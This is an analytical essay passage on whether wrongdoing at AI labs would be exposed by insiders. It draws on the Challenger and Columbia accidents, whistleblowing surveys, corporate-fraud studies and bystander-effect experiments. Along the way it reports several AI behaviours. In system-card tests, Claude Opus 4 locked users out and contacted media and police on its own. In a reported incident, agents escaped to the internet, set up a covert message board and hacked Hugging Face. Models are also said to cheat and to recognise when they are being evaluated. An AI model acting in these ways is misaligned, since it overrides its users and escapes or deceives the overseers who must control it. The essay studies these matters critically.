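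### Models as reporters

An AI agent that runs a test sees the result, so it could in principle report it. Claude Opus 4 did something similar in tests described in its system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. When the model had control of a computer, had instructions to act boldly and encountered serious wrongdoing by its user, it often locked the user out of systems or sent evidence to the media and law enforcement.

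However, a lab with thousands of agents doesn't gain thousands of independent witnesses, because copies of a model share the same weights and training. If the company trains the model never to contact outsiders, it has probably prevented nearly all of the copies from reporting. If instead each run had an independent one in a thousand chance of sending a report, 10,000 runs that included evidence of the wrongdoing would make a report almost certain.

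The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a model wrongly accused somebody in one of every 10,000 tasks, a million ordinary tasks would produce about 100 false reports. An agent often sees only a few files, without context, and a user can invent a scandal to see how the agent responds. A regulator also has no established way to question a model or judge how reliable it is.

Anthropic gives reasons of this kind in its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. It accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party, after trying everything else, could in principle be compatible with safety. But it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it says society has no support in place for AI whistleblowing. For now, it wants Claude to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. Claude may object, decline to take part, or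 use a reporting channel opened to it by someone with the authority to do so.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), likewise barred models from adopting whistleblowing as a goal of their own. OpenAI has since revised it.

An AI's refusal to help could still provide some of the protection that human staff once did. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic makes the same historical point as Davidson and colleagues, that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many hands, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. People outside the lab wouldn't learn what happened from a refusal, but it may force the leaders to use people instead, which would raise K again.

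How many people in a lab know about wrongdoing depends on which model its leaders use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access Claude models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it. A lab's leaders can also order a new model with different training, if the engineers who build it cooperate.

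## When the people who know do not see it as wrong

In the example so far, the executives know that the model failed its weapons test and lie about it. But a lab could release the same model without anybody lying. Suppose an earlier model gives a little help with a biological weapon, and the testers decide that this doesn't matter because the same facts are in textbooks. They raise the threshold for failure, the lab releases the model, and no attack follows. The next model gives slightly more help, and the testers find a reason to accept that too. After four or five releases, a model that gives very effective help passes the test, and all nine people who saw the result sincerely believe the announcement.

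This is the normalization of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the decision to launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct.

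### The O-ring record

Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments with a nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it as backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which published the record below, reported that neither NASA nor Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

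| Launch | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 4 April 1983 | Heat had reached the primary rings in both nozzle joints | Nobody mentioned it at the next flight's review |
| 3 February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated a maximum possible erosion, and NASA accepted the risk |
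| 24 January 1985 | After exceptional cold, gas had passed the primary rings in four joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but" acceptable |
| 29 April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| 28 January 1986 | The joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight | Challenger was lost |

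The process began with the erosion of November 1981. Thiokol's engineers attributed it to a jet of hot gas that had passed through small holes in the putty shielding the ring. After the damage of February 1984, they relied on a calculation that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. The engineers now had an acceptable limit, with a margin of about 5%, for erosion that the design had never allowed for. The shuttle kept coming back, which seemed to confirm the limit, and engineers judged each new case by whether it fell within the range they had already seen.

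In April 1985 a ring lost almost twice as much material as the supposed maximum. The engineers explained that too, concluding that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal a ring that wasn't sealing, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. But they already knew that higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

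In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains why this didn't alarm people more. A flight without damage often followed one with damage, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Some of the worst damage happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected to see them again. Once damage was frequent, the shuttle seemed to be behaving as predicted.

### Problems that nobody was hiding

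In Vaughan's account, everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and the way they defined the risk is what matters. She rejects the usual explanation that individuals kept bad news from their bosses. She instead blames "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's layers, and its leaders' dependence on other people's summaries, can obscure how serious a problem is without anyone intending it. In February 1985, for instance, an 18-page analysis of the cold-weather damage had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature by the time it reached the top-level review.

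Not everyone knew about the problem, though. The chief of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". The Presidential Commission also found that those who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Many people outside the booster programme had never heard of the problem, and most of those inside it had come to think the danger was tolerable.

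A few people inside still thought the risk was intolerable. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned a vice president that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began an October report with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." These warnings were disclosures in the sense used here, but they reached only people who had already accepted the risk.

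### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers had come to accept foam strikes as they had O-ring erosion, though the shuttle's specifications allowed neither. The board compared the engineers' experience base to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

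The foam case is more troubling for the headcount argument because, before Columbia's last flight, no engineer seems to have objected as Boisjoly did. NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles since before the first launch, so it treated foam damage as maintenance, and investigators found no series of memos raising concerns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "a pattern of acceptance" throughout the organisation, so safety staff were no better placed to object. Engineers did become alarmed about the final strike while Columbia was in orbit, but managers turned down their request for photographs of the damage.

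*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's findings therefore support her theory less than those of an independent investigation would.

### Fewer people who count

Someone who has all the facts but sees nothing wrong isn't holding anything back, so they aren't one of the silent witnesses people usually picture in a cover-up, any of whom might talk. By definition, they don't count towards K either.

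Suppose 1,000 people at a lab know the facts. If all of them see the conduct as wrong, the chance of a disclosure within a year is 63% at the invented rate. If 980 of them have accepted a revised standard, only the other 20 might disclose it, and the chance falls to 2.0%. If the lab then hires another 1,000 people and trains them in the revised standard so thoroughly that none of them objects, twice as many people know the facts, but the chance is still 2.0%.

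This also changes what we can learn from silence. If 1,000 people would all recognise a wrong, a year without a disclosure is some evidence that none occurred, because a real wrong would go undisclosed for a year only 37% of the time. If only 20 would recognise it, we should expect a quiet year whether or not there is anything to disclose.

### Newcomers and outsiders

If a tenth of those 1,000 recruits kept the standard they arrived with, 120 people might expose the wrongdoing, and the yearly chance of exposure would rise from 2.0% to 11%. That chance therefore depends heavily on whether newcomers recognize wrongdoing that their colleagues have come to accept.

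Vaughan writes that newcomers may adopt a practice without questioning it, or may object at first and then go along once they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here". If each of those 100 objecting recruits stopped objecting after three months, the chance of a disclosure that year would be only 4.4%. A lab that kept hiring would always have some people in their first three months, but this advantage comes from the rate of hiring and would disappear if the lab stayed large but stopped growing.

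Lawrence Mulloy, who took over NASA's booster project in November 1982, is a discouraging example. He told the commission that nobody expected O-ring erosion when he arrived, and he agreed that the first signs were bad. He then accepted one limit after another, and he both imposed the 1985 launch constraint and waived it.

People whose standards came from elsewhere were better at seeing the problem. In 1979 a NASA engineer showed the test data to a company that made O-rings, whose officials' first reaction was that NASA was asking the ring to do more than it was designed for. In March 1984 George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, compared the shuttle's joints with those of the Titan rocket, which had flown over a thousand joints without a failure. He thought the shuttle's were more likely to fail and asked for a panel to study the putty. Ebeling had spent about 25 years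 in the solid rocket industry, but he was a hydraulics engineer by profession and had never accepted that a seal should be exposed to that much heat.

These are a few people from one programme, and the commission had reason to look for those who had been right. Their cases still suggest that training in another field may protect someone's judgement for longer than being a newcomer does. But none of them exposed the problem. The O-ring company's officials gave an opinion when asked, and Morefield wrote to Mulloy.

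The advantage of newcomers is even less certain at an AI lab that grows as fast as Anthropic has. A new recruit can notice that a practice looks reckless but may not know that the lab used to have a stricter rule. Long-serving staff remember the rule but have had years to get used to breaking it. Vaughan proposes bringing in outside observers trained to study workplace cultures and replacing them every year, before they too adopt the staff's view.

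### The idea applied to AI labs

Writers have begun to apply the concept to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. Willison, a software developer, worries that nobody will take the weakness seriously until it causes economic harm big enough to make headlines. A company that connects a vulnerable agent to its email and suffers no attack may conclude that the arrangement is safe, much as NASA did when a shuttle returned safely.

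OpenAI's account of how its agents hacked Hugging Face is the closest parallel to the O-ring record so far. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that models in testing were escaping to the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert because agents had set up a makeshift message board that helped them get through the network. On-call staff let the evaluation continue. The main attack began on 8 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It also reportedly filed another incident, the hijacking of a German wiki, under research rather than security.

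Such signals would have been easy to discount because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Staff would have expected some hacking, just as shuttle engineers expected anomalies on every flight. But two missed signals in about a month don't show that staff had come to accept such escapes as normal. To show that, we would need evidence that they had seen similar escapes before, judged them acceptable, and used that judgement to dismiss the next one.

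Outsiders reacted very differently to the same events. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research produced a 91-page report that alarmed readers within hours. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had found OpenAI's own report short on reflection about its decisions and safety culture, and he thought the outsiders' report was far more shocking (thezvi, 2026, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). This comparison is a little unfair to the on-call staff, who had to decide before anyone knew about the attack.

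A lab can also reinterpret a written standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. When critics accused the company of skipping some of them, it replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that safeguards against misalignment were required only if a model also showed long-range autonomy. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. NASA managers did something similar. In December 1982 the agency reclassified the booster joint as having no dependable backup, but managers kept citing the secondary ring as a reason to fly.

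Some departures may have become routine inside several labs. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often run models internally without safeguards. This is normalization only if a lab had promised or previously required safeguards for internal use. Otherwise, the practice may be dangerous, but staff haven't drifted from an earlier standard.

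Like a safe landing, a passed safety test can be misleading. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them. A team that has relaxed its standards could point to a run of good results that came partly from models recognising the tests.

### Judging with hindsight

Engineers revise limits all the time, and most revisions cause no disaster, so few people write about them. Critics can therefore apply the label "normalization of deviance" to any judgement that turned out badly. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the Columbia board replied that the comparison is possible only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. NASA did stop flying, sometimes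 for months, when it found faults that could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle. Vaughan herself warns that looking back from an accident hides the mistakes an organisation avoided.

The objection has less force against Challenger than against the foam decisions. The erosion of April 1985 contradicted Thiokol's calculation at the time, and Boisjoly wrote that July that the same failure could happen in a joint between segments, which is where Challenger's booster failed. The temperature data were also available, but on the night before the launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, all four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

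This objection has more force against the OpenAI case. The company admitted that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". Experts still disagree about what such incidents mean. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) takes a position between those of security specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom see a crisis of alignment. An engineer who treated an escape as an ordinary security bug may have believed from the start that it was one.

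A lab can reduce the problem by writing down the limit before the test, along with what it will do if a model exceeds it. If the lab publishes both the limit and the result, outsiders can see when the standard has moved, even if nobody inside thinks there is anything to report.

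## How often insiders report what they see

The calculations so far have used an invented disclosure rate of one in a thousand a year. In studies of real employees, the share of those who see wrongdoing and report it ranges from about half to less than one in a hundred, depending mostly on whom they tell.

To expose wrongdoing, an insider has to see it, recognise it as wrong and tell someone inside or outside the lab. The recipient then has to believe the report, and somebody has to establish the facts publicly. The chance of exposure is the product of the chances at each stage. For example, if half of those who recognise a wrong report it internally, a tenth of those then go outside, and a fifth of the outside reports lead to exposure, each person who recognises the wrong has a 1% chance of exposing it. No study follows people through every stage, so the estimates have to come from different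 sources.

### What federal employees did

The best evidence on the early stages comes from *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), a report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals. In 2010 the board sent a survey to 71,970 employees, and 58% responded. The board asked whether they had personally observed, or obtained direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency in the past 12 months, and about 11% said yes.

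That 11% counts only employees who both saw wrongdoing and recognised it, since an employee who watched a fraud and thought it was normal practice would have answered no. The figure also depends heavily on the question asked. The board's later *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* reports that, in the same year, 34% of federal employees said they had seen or experienced at least one prohibited personnel practice, a category that includes nepotism and retaliation.

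The survey then asked people who had seen something whom they had told. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) sorted the 3,677 who answered into groups.

| What they did | Share |
|---|---|
| Told nobody | 36% |
| Told only family, friends, co-workers or someone unspecified | 16% |
| Reported only inside the agency | 38% |
| Reported through an outside channel, with or without an inside report | 10% |

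Only the last two groups made a disclosure in the sense used here, so the rate is 48%. Counting everyone who told somebody would raise it to 64%, but that includes the sixth of witnesses who told only people such as a spouse or a nearby colleague. Because the question covered a single year, 48% is also a fair estimate of p for this kind of wrongdoing.

Only about 2% of witnesses reported solely outside the agency. Of the 359 who used an outside channel, 272 had also reported internally. The outside category is broad and includes union representatives, whom 7.2% of witnesses told. Only 1.8% told a member of Congress or congressional staff, 1.5% told a law enforcement official, and 0.6% told the news media. More than 50 times as many witnesses told their immediate supervisor as told the news media.

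These habits seem stable. When the board asked the same question in 1992, 0.2% of witnesses had gone to the media. Between 1992 and 2010, the share who told their supervisor fell from 36% to 33%, and the share who told nobody fell from 40% to 35%. But the board found little change in people's willingness to take action that could have an effect.

### What company employees say they did

Surveys of companies tend to find higher rates. The best known is the Global Business Ethics Survey, run by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit. In its 2023 edition, 72% of respondents worldwide who had observed misconduct said they had reported it, inside or outside the organisation, according to the compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger. The US figure was 69% in the Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) describes an earlier survey of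 more than 4,600 US employees, in which 45% had seen misconduct and 65% of those had reported it.

The 2023 figure is global and the earlier ones are American, so the increase doesn't show that employees are becoming braver. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, also gives a much lower rate, with half of those who witness misconduct not reporting it. The difference between 50% and 72% probably reflects who answered and what counted as a report more than any change in behaviour. The federal data show how much the rate can depend on what is counted alone.

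These rates are all self-reported. People may remember mentioning a problem in passing as reporting it, and those who stayed silent and feel bad about it may skip the survey. Both errors would push the published rate above the true one. Even so, a true rate below a third for everyday misconduct would be surprising.

So the headcount argument is right that many employees speak up, but they speak mostly to their own organisation.

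### Who stays silent

Dungan and colleagues compared federal employees who reported wrongdoing they had witnessed with those who witnessed it and did nothing, using 14 measures of their attitudes and workplaces. Concern for people beyond one's own group was the strongest predictor of reporting. A one-point increase on its five-point scale was associated with 1.32 times the odds of reporting. People were less likely to report if they worried about harming the agency's reputation or their relationships with co-workers, or if they doubted that the matter was serious enough or that they had enough proof.

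A lab's leaders can create doubt about proof, for instance by telling the six testers that engineers have since fixed the model.

Fear of reprisal did not predict whether people had actually reported, but retaliation may still deter some of them. Witnesses who said confidentiality and protection from reprisal mattered to them were less likely to have reported. The survey also measured fear after people had decided whether to report, so some who reported and suffered no reprisal may have stopped being afraid.

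When the board asked all its respondents what would encourage them to report, 97% said it would be important that the activity might endanger people's lives, and only 16% said a cash award would be important. The board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about the consequences for themselves. That is encouraging for a case like the failed weapons test, but answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to how people behave.

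### What people say they would do

In an experiment that Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange published in 2012, a researcher asked Dutch university students to write a message persuading other students to join a study of sensory deprivation. He made it clear that the study was risky and that he meant to hide the risks from the recruits. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) report in *On the dynamics of disobedience* that 77% of the students did everything he asked. Only 9.4% blew the whistle, according to Dungan and colleagues. The remaining students, about 14%, refused to write the message but did not report him.

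When the experimenters described the situation to people, most predicted that they would blow the whistle, according to an article from the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute.

The researcher openly disregarded his volunteers' safety. In the 2017 version, which closely followed the original procedure, he told students in Italy that earlier volunteers had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of isolation, and that he had refused to release some who asked to stop. He said he now wanted to isolate people for 72 hours, and that his career mattered more to him than a human being's safety. He then left each student alone for two minutes to think about it.

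Predictions go wrong partly because a question like "Would you report a dangerous study?" reveals that the study is dangerous and that reporting is an option. The students in the room had come to do a writing task for a psychologist who seemed to be in charge, and they had to reach both conclusions themselves within minutes. People also risk nothing by saying that they would be brave. The federal survey shows a milder sign of this gap between what people say and what they do, since fear of reprisal predicted what witnesses said they would do in future but not what they had done.

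The 9.4% isn't a yearly disclosure rate, and the share of a lab's employees who report wrongdoing could be higher or lower. Employees might report more often than the students did because they have months to think, can consult a lawyer and may know the people at risk. They might report less often because the students had no salary or shares to lose and owed nothing to a man they had just met. The study is firmer evidence that surveys of intentions can overstate reporting. Even if most of a lab's staff say they would report a cover-up, fewer than one in ten might do so.

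### Who brings out corporate fraud

Fraud at large companies resembles a lab's gravest secrets more than everyday misconduct does, because executives usually run it and have strong reasons to hide it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, final version 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each fraud. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that seemed frivolous. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. The cases ended in settlements, almost always without an admission of wrongdoing. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case.

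Managers or the board revealed 64 of the frauds, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The other 152 came out as follows.

| Who brought it out | Frauds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| News media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
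| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Supporters of the headcount argument can fairly point out that employees were the first to expose more of the frauds than any other group. But Dyck and colleagues also argue that few if any frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, employees knew about nearly all 152 frauds and were the first to expose about one in six.

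The count may understate how many frauds employees exposed. The paper credits whoever started the scandal, so for Enron it lists the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower. It also acknowledges that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others on the list. If employees had prompted half of the cases credited to the media and short sellers, the employee total would rise from 26 to 47. Some of the 64 frauds that companies revealed themselves could also have come to light because an employee complained to the board.

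Money appears to make a large difference to whether employees report fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, and under the False Claims Act a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The difference remained after accounting for how heavily regulated each industry was and how many layers of management its companies had. So p isn't fixed, and the lower rate may apply to a lab whose misconduct doesn't defraud the government.

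### Frauds that never come out

All 216 frauds came to light, so this sample has the same selection problem as the scandals Grimes used. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its other clients had to hire new auditors. Regulators, investors, reporters and the new auditors all had strong reason to search these companies for similar fraud. The researchers compared how much existing fraud came to light at these companies and at companies that had used other auditors.

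The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that researchers found about three times as much fraud at former Andersen clients as at other companies. Suppose that ten in every hundred companies in both groups were committing fraud, and that the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients caught all ten. Ordinary scrutiny would have caught only three or four of the ten elsewhere. On that reasoning, about two in three frauds normally go undetected.

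The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. The evidence supports this reasonably well, since the two groups looked alike before the collapse and had similar detection rates again after the special scrutiny faded. The estimate also depends on the scrutiny having caught every fraud. If it missed some, the normal detection rate is below one in three.

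Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how often employees expose serious corporate wrongdoing. Employees exposed 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds. If ten employees knew about a typical fraud, each had about a 0.4% chance of exposing it, or 0.2% a year if it lasted two years. If 100 knew, the yearly chance per person was about 0.02%. Secret tips to journalists could nearly double these figures.

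The figure of 0.2% a year is a rate of exposure, so the rate of disclosure must have been higher. It is close to the 0.4% that comes from counting only the FBI's hair examiners in Grimes's data, and far above the 4 in a million that he preferred. Both estimates are still weak, but together they suggest that the invented rate of one in a thousand wasn't absurd for exposure by someone who knows of serious wrongdoing.

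A lab could be harder to expose than these companies were. Auditors, analysts and short sellers, who study company accounts for a living, exposed 59 of the 152 frauds. Far fewer outsiders have both the skill and the access to check whether a lab has told the truth about a weapons test.

### A correct tip that nobody acted on

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, told Congress it took him four hours to see through Madoff's numbers. He then spent several years trying to warn people, according to The Washington Times (2009). The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and December 2008, when Madoff confessed.

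The SEC's inspector general investigated how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. He found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff or his family had influenced the staff who examined his firm, and concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information", according to beSpacific's *Executive Summary, Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009). Staff never took the basic steps needed to find out whether Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. The inspector general said the SEC could have uncovered it well before Madoff confessed if staff had followed up properly, as Truthdig's *SEC Missed Multiple Opportunities to Bust Madoff* reports.

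Markopolos was an outsider working from the numbers, so his warnings weren't disclosures in the sense used here. An insider with internal records might have been harder to ignore, but the SEC could have demanded the records itself. Six credible complaints to a regulator with legal powers produced no exposure in 16 years. People remember this case because the failure was so bad, so it doesn't show that regulators ignore every tip. Still, judging whether a model's answers would really help someone build a biological weapon is a harder technical question than the one the SEC faced.

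### A range for the disclosure rate

How often employees report minor office misconduct is a poor guide to how often they would report a lab's most serious concealed wrongdoing. Of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing, 58% described the most serious case as some form of waste, most often a badly managed programme, and fewer than 5% described a danger to public health or safety. A supervisor who hears about a wasteful contract often has no part in it and can fix it, but the testers' supervisor may be one of the executives hiding the result.

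Federal employees also have a formal duty to disclose waste, fraud and corruption. And 44% of the witnesses said the wrongdoing happened frequently, which gave them repeated chances to gather proof and change their minds about reporting it. Employees at an AI lab would have fewer such chances if leaders hid a single failed test.

Severity could also raise p. The importance that respondents gave to saving lives suggests that most people would take more risks to prevent a biological attack than to stop a wasteful contract, even allowing for the gap between intentions and actions. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the effects of secrecy and of how leaders choose whom to trust. Senior people may also be no more willing to report than others. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said they had concerns about misconduct in the past two years that they chose not to report,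 compared with 19% of employees. But board members may see more misconduct, so they don't necessarily report a smaller share of it.

The ranges below estimate the chance that one person who knows about the wrongdoing, and recognises it as wrong, will report it within a year. The figures for everyday misconduct come fairly directly from the surveys, but those for grave, hidden wrongdoing are guesses informed by the experiment and the fraud records.

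| Who hears about it | Everyday misconduct | Grave, deliberately hidden wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inside who could act | 40–70% | 10–50% |
| A regulator, the police or a legislator | 2–5% | 0.1–5% |
| A journalist or outside group | About 1% | 0.1–1% |

If nine people know about the failed test and each decides independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one reports it internally within a year is 61% or more. The chance that at least one tells a journalist or outside group is between 1% and 9%. The chance that at least one tells an official is between 1% and 37%, and the official would still have to act on it.

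## How colleagues change each other's decision to speak

The ranges above assume that each of the nine people who saw the failed weapons test decides independently whether to speak. This assumption can fail in two ways. Each person may become less willing to speak as more people learn the secret, so p falls as K rises. People may also tend to make the same decision, in which case a thousand people who know provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of disclosure.

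### When somebody else could report it

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments while a man murdered Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story prompted an experiment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. During the discussion, another participant, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more students were listening.

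| People who could hear | Share of students who reported in time | Chance that at least one would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The middle column shows diffusion of responsibility, since each student was less likely to act when others could. The last column applies the independence formula to each row's rate, as Darley and Latané did in a footnote. Using the formula is reasonable here because the students couldn't hear what the others were doing. As the group grew, each student's willingness to act fell almost exactly enough to offset the extra people. If employees behaved like this, a secret that five people knew would be no more likely to get out than a secret that one person knew.

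People in the larger groups were also slower to report. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported the seizure, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening. By the end of six minutes, 62% of people in that second group had reported it. If five people each reported at that rate, at least one report would be almost certain. But the delay alone could be enough for a lab that needs secrecy only until a product launch.

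But such a close cancellation is partly luck, because the experiment was very small. Only 13 students were in the condition with five listeners, and four of them reported in time. With two more reports, the last figure in the table would be 95%, and with two fewer it would be 57%.

The evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. At that rate, ten more bystanders would raise a 90% chance of help to 96%. This is compatible with the seizure experiment, because the footage can't show whether each person would have been more willing to help alone.

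Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, and many of the bystanders had probably been drinking. Their 91% figure is also much higher than estimates from police files and from observers in bars. The bigger problem with applying the result to a lab is that a street fight is obvious to everyone who sees it, and the bystanders don't work for either of the people fighting.

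*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019), a study of ordinary workplaces, reports a survey of teams at a Fortune 500 company and two experiments. The survey covered 132 employees and their managers, and the experiments involved 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). In the survey and both experiments, people were less willing to raise a problem with senior management when they thought colleagues also knew about it. This held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt that speaking up was safe and would make a difference. The researchers expected the effect to be strongest where colleagues got on well with managers, since any of them could then have raised the problem.

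This is good evidence that p falls, but it doesn't show whether management was less likely to hear about a problem when more people knew about it. And employees could raise most of these problems without risking their careers.

Diffusion of responsibility depends on how many other people someone *believes* know about the wrongdoing. The executives in the example could tell the six testers that the legal and security teams had reviewed the result. Each tester might then feel less need to act, even if nobody else had seen it. A tester who knows that only nine people have seen the result can't easily assume that someone else will report it. Compartmentalization could therefore make people feel more responsible but also make them easier to identify, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

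### The volunteer's dilemma

Someone who weighs the consequences rationally may also leave a disclosure to others. *Let George Do It* recounts the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups are less likely to obtain something that would benefit all their members. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann turned the problem into a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma. If at least one person acts, everyone gains b. Each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. In a lab, b might be the value each person places on exposing the failed test, and c the expected harm from retaliation.

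Suppose that K people know, that they can't coordinate, and that each speaks with the same probability p. A person who speaks gets b − c for certain. A person who stays silent gets b only if at least one of the other K − 1 people speaks, which is worth b × (1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)) on average. If speaking were the better choice, everyone would speak, and each of them would then do better to leave it to the others. If silence were better, nobody would speak, and each would then want to. The only stable value of p makes the two choices equally good:

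b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1))

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(K − 1) = c/b. The chance that all K people stay silent is therefore

(1 − p)^K = (c/b)^(K/(K − 1))

If the cost is half the benefit, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that anyone speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

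In this model, a larger group is less likely to produce a disclosure, so the headcount argument is false even as a comparison between larger and smaller groups. For any one person, the chance that everyone else stays silent is c/b, whatever the size of the group. That person may also speak, but the chance of that shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so the chance of a disclosure falls towards 1 − c/b. That limit is 50% here, but would be only 10% if c were nine-tenths of b.

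*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports an experiment in which people played the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, whereas the theory predicts they would be less likely to.

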